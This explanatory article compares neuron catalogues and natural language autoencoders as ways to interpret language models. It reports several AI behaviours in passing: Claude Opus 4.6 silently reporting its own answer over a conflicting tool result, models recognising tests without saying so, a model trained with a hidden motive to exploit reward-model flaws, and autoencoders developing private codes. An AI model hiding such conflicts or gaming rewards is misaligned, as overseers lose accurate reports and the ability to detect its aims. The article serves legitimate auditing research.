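A sparse autoencoder's latents are part of a separate network that researchers train to reconstruct a language model's activations. The resulting catalogue therefore has gaps, leaves part of each activation unexplained, and changes with the dictionary's size and random initialization. In 2026, researchers tried two alternatives. Some returned to cataloguing neurons, which are parts of the model itself and whose number is known. Others trained a language model to describe each activation in ordinary English, without a fixed list of features.

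### The argument that networks are already clean

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. This number is known, and a list of neurons has no reconstruction error because the model computes with them directly. Researchers had stopped treating neurons as the units to catalogue because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition.

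In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that this explanation, which he helped propose, was wrong. The most famous mixed neuron, in an image model, fired for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share. In another well-known example, a circuit in InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if stored there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the same pattern.

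The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames the network's architecture and the weak tools of the time. When he retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, and large ones had neurons for particular cars. If shortage of space caused superposition, the small versions should have had neurons that mixed unrelated things.

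This is good evidence that the mixed neurons in one image model were avoidable, but weaker evidence about language models. Elhage and colleagues found superposition in their toy networks when features were rare, and text probably contains many more rare features than an image classifier needs.

For language models, Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron branches out from its original meaning into related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were unrelated. Another neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on base64 strings in web addresses, and those strings turned out to encode words with "pr".

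Cammarata also gives a preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Neurons in current models multiply two numbers, so a neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative. He counts these two poles separately. About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

These percentages depend on how much weak activity researchers count and how broadly they define a neuron's function. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata accepts this and advises readers to treat the percentages as rough.

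In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe GPT-2's neurons and found only about 1.7% of them interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The blogger thezvi points out that this figure and the newer 90% aren't directly comparable. The older figure comes from a much smaller model and a score for automatic descriptions, while the newer one estimates how many functions each pole has. The increase therefore reflects better tools, a different model and a different question.

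### How Goodfire tested neurons

The essay relies mostly on examples. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more systematic measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model.

They first tested how many neuron activations the model needs. Removing the weakest 92.2% each time the model ran raised its language-modelling loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, so an analyst who wants to know what a neuron usually does can concentrate on these extremes.

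The researchers then redefined a mixed neuron by the subcircuits around it rather than by whether the texts that activate it look similar. A subcircuit consists of the earlier neurons that drive a neuron and the later ones that use its output. They grouped similar subcircuits into modes, so two texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the network handles them in the same way. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. But some were still polysemantic under this definition, and one neuron for Colorado had a rare extra mode for tornadoes.

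This definition suits a safety argument better than one based on similarity of meaning, because it concerns what the network does with a neuron's output. But a mode that has little effect on average can still matter. If a neuron for status reports had a rare mode for false reports, it would probably count as having one dominant mode, just as a neuron for Colorado might.

To label the neurons, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on them and write short descriptions. They tested these in three ways:

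| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Use the description to predict whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Predict the neuron's strong activations from the description and put the predictions back into the model | repairs 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron |
| Write new text intended to activate the neuron | stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of text |

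The 95% score has the same weakness as similar scores for latents, because random text is easy to rule out. The second test is much better because it measures whether the description preserves what the neuron contributes to the model, but more than a quarter of the repairable damage remains.

None of these results shows by itself that neurons are special, because Korznikov and colleagues got good label scores even for some latents that read random directions. Tigges and colleagues also use random directions as a baseline, and the neurons' margin over that baseline is better evidence that they are special than their scores alone.

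There is also support from outside Goodfire. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents, and used this to build a method for tracing circuits through neurons. If both kinds of circuit are equally sparse, one of the main practical reasons for training a dictionary disappears.

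### Why a complete list of neurons is not a complete list of features

Cammarata's larger hope resembles that of enumerative safety. He suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than extracting one vague concept such as deception, because explaining one neuron limits the possible explanations of the others. He calls the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative".

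Some reactions were much less cautious. thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who thought the day the essay was published might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning, and a commenter who said interpretability researchers were calmer about it. thezvi considers it an important advance but doesn't think it shows that interpretability will soon be solved.

The main objection is that partial descriptions of each neuron don't add up to a full account of the model. If Cammarata's estimate also held for Llama-3.1-8B, about 18,000 to 37,000 of its poles would still be unexplained. Descriptions of the other poles would cover their main functions but might leave out offshoots and weak activity, which could still matter on an input an adversary chose.

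A model may also represent more features, such as people, places and ideas, than it has neurons. It then has to represent some of them by combinations of neurons, and a list of neurons leaves out those combinations even if every neuron has a clear meaning. For example, the list could accurately label one neuron for lying and another for software tests, but have no entry for a lie about test results, which only their joint activity indicates.

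Clean neurons would not remove interference either. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer's 14,336 neurons write to a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular, and accidental connections between them remain. A list of neurons also leaves out attention, which has no neurons of this kind.

Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it benefits if people believe that models are easy to understand. It has also changed its view of the best units. Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* had called sparse autoencoders the most successful class of interpreter models so far. Goodfire may have abandoned that method because of the evidence, but its estimates are preliminary and need replication by researchers with no stake in the result.

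### Turning an activation into text and back

The alternative to a better list is to have no list. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that they had developed at Anthropic. Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a short piece of English text. It works as follows:

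1. Researchers record an activation h from one layer of the model they want to study, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
2. A copy of the model, called the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt in which h takes the place of one token. It writes four or five short snippets describing h.
3. Another copy, called the reconstructor, reads only this text. It has no layers beyond the one that h came from. A learned formula converts its activation on the last token into an estimate of the original, ĥ.
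4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a smaller error.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so they gave both copies preliminary training. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. After this training, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and joint training raised that to between 60% and 80%. A penalty also keeps the verbaliser close to its initial writing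 style.

The preliminary training makes the text readable but also introduces a bias, because the verbaliser starts by imitating another model's guesses about what happens inside a language model.

One experiment shows that the text can be connected to the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was given a couplet to complete whose first line ended in "grab it", and the verbaliser's text suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references in the text to mouse references and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two reconstructed activations to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" replaced "rabbit" as the usual rhymes, although the steering worked only about half the time.

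### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's text mentioned that language long before the model switched to it, and often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, so they searched for such examples and found them.

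In another case, the model had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model still reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and used that instead of the tool's result, and attribution graphs supported this explanation. The text also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict rather than planned to deceive anyone.

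During the audit, the researchers also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. For each transcript, they described 50 randomly chosen tokens from the model's responses and counted the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 26% on a standard coding benchmark and 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, compared with less than 1% in ordinary use. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards test awareness and tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic.

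These results suggest that the text tracks something connected with being tested, but not that the percentages measure how often the model believes it is being tested. In one scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the method detected test awareness less often than the model openly stated it. The statements took up only a small part of responses thousands of tokens long, so random sampling mostly missed them. Even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention the test.

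### The auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the auditing game in which researchers had trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models. This time the auditor was an AI agent, and in the hardest version it had no access to the training data. The agent found the model's underlying motive 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

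Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The researchers had trained both the dictionary and the natural language autoencoder on general text that included none of the documents about reward models. The dictionary had a latent for chocolate in recipes, one of the model's odd habits, but none for the idea that connected the habits. The natural language autoencoder's verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some information from the documents, and it could describe the connection even though its own training didn't include them.

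This is the clearest advantage of written descriptions over latents. They aren't limited to concepts that were common in the autoencoder's training text, and a sentence can express a relationship between concepts. But the auditor misses the motive in 85% of attempts. The result also depended on the layer. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model revealed individual habits but not the motive they shared.

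Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide more evidence that the descriptions contain information from the activation. They fine-tuned copies of four open models to hint at a secret word without saying it. They gave each copy the same prompts, none of which contained the word, and used verbalisers trained on the original models to describe the copies' activations. The descriptions named the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the prompts were identical, the verbalisers couldn't have got the word from them.

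### False claims and missing explanations

The descriptions often contain invented details. A description may correctly identify a text's topic as Korean historical records but then name a source that the text doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. They also found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, and they recommend reading for themes and checking important findings with other methods.

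Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the training objective. Suppose a description says that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part to identify the activation, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without increasing the reconstruction error. The rhyming experiment doesn't fully answer this objection, because changing "rabbit" to "mouse" shows that a word points to a particular activation, but not that every claim about the activation's role is true.

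Šekrst and Geld also object to the advice to check findings by other methods. The advice works for the language-switching case, where researchers could look for the faulty training data. But for hidden motives and strategic deception, researchers studying a real model have no known answer to check against. Šekrst and Geld propose separating the words that identify an activation from the claims about what it does, and treating those claims as hypotheses until an intervention supports them.

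Two experiments support the distinction between identifying and explaining. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used a released reconstructor to compare true descriptions with false ones. The true description beat descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It won only 60.2% of the time against a fluent description with one false claim. With only 35 of these comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 73%, which includes chance. The reconstructor could also compare each description with the real activation, which a human reader can't do.

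*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) replaced individual claims in a released verbaliser's text with false alternatives. Only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims tested noticeably affected the reconstruction. That figure is a lower bound on the share of claims that reflect the activation, because a control showed that reconstruction often fails to register content known to be there. Still, the reconstruction score mostly reflects the text's general subject, so a good score is little evidence for any specific claim.

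Dingeto also trained small systems on artificial data, and in all five standard runs the two copies developed private codes, in which the verbaliser used false wording that its own reconstructor had learned to interpret. This doesn't seem to have happened in the larger systems. Translating the text into French or paraphrasing it barely affected Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' reconstructions, and Denamganaï also found that rewriting had little effect. But the training objective allows private codes, so researchers need to repeat these checks for each new autoencoder.

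Better training can reduce false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final training stage that rewards claims a judge can verify and penalises false ones. The verbaliser for Qwen3-8B became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When the researchers used this reward throughout training, the text became vague. The judge can also check claims about the input text, but not claims about a hidden intention, because it has nothing to compare them with.

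Bazzani and Mossing also tested directly whether the verbaliser's text explains why a model behaves as it does. They gave Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. If the model chose a wrong answer, they removed the misleading mark to see whether the mark had caused the error. A judge then had to determine from the verbaliser's text whether it had. Scores improved early in training but not afterwards, and none of the changes to the method helped. Some other abilities got worse with longer training, even though reconstruction kept improving.

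One possible reason is that a single activation contains little information about what the model would have done without the hint. If so, a better verbaliser wouldn't help, and researchers would have to change the input and run the model again.

### Neurons and descriptions on the five tests

Neurons and written descriptions each solve a different part of the problem with latents:

| Test | Sparse autoencoder | Neurons | Natural language autoencoder |
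|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | misses many rare features | includes every MLP neuron, but not combinations or attention | can describe rare concepts, but only at the tokens someone selects |
| One entry per feature | entries vary with size, sparsity and random start | fixed units, though some have several modes | no entries |
| Correct labels | partly predict when latents fire | good on strong activity, less certain on rare modes | themes fairly reliable, details often false |
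| Effect on behaviour | researchers can remove or steer latents | researchers can change parts of the model directly | researchers can edit the text and steer with the difference |
| Unfamiliar inputs | some latents fail on new kinds of text | the weights stay the same, but the labels may not hold | the text can still be informative for fine-tuned copies, with no guarantee |

Written descriptions of activations don't form a fixed list of entries, which is a serious problem for showing that a model lacks a particular mechanism. An auditor with a list of neurons can say how many remain unexplained, but one with written descriptions can say only how many activations have been described, out of a practically unlimited number. If none of the descriptions mentions deception, the model may have no mechanism for it, the verbaliser may have left it out, or the auditor may have picked the wrong tokens.

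The choice of which tokens to describe matters a great deal. If the verbaliser's descriptions mention a secret at 14% of positions, and positions are independent, describing 20 random positions gives a 95% chance of finding it. If the relevant thought appears on only one token in a transcript of 2,000, describing 50 random tokens gives a 2.5% chance. Describing every token takes a lot of compute, because Anthropic's verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, or about 5 million for a transcript of 10,000 tokens.

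Torrielli and colleagues found a less compute-intensive way to choose which tokens to describe. On three of their four datasets, describing the most promising 5% of positions achieved 95.8% of the success rate of describing them all. A token's position within the chat format was usually a better guide than signals from inside the model. But they trained this selection on examples of known threats, so it may not pick the right tokens for an unfamiliar threat.

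Neurons are the better starting point for reasoning about how a model will behave on untested inputs, because the weights connecting them are the same for every input. Written descriptions are better for forming a hypothesis about why a model gave one strange answer. Researchers could then test that hypothesis by intervening on neurons or latents.
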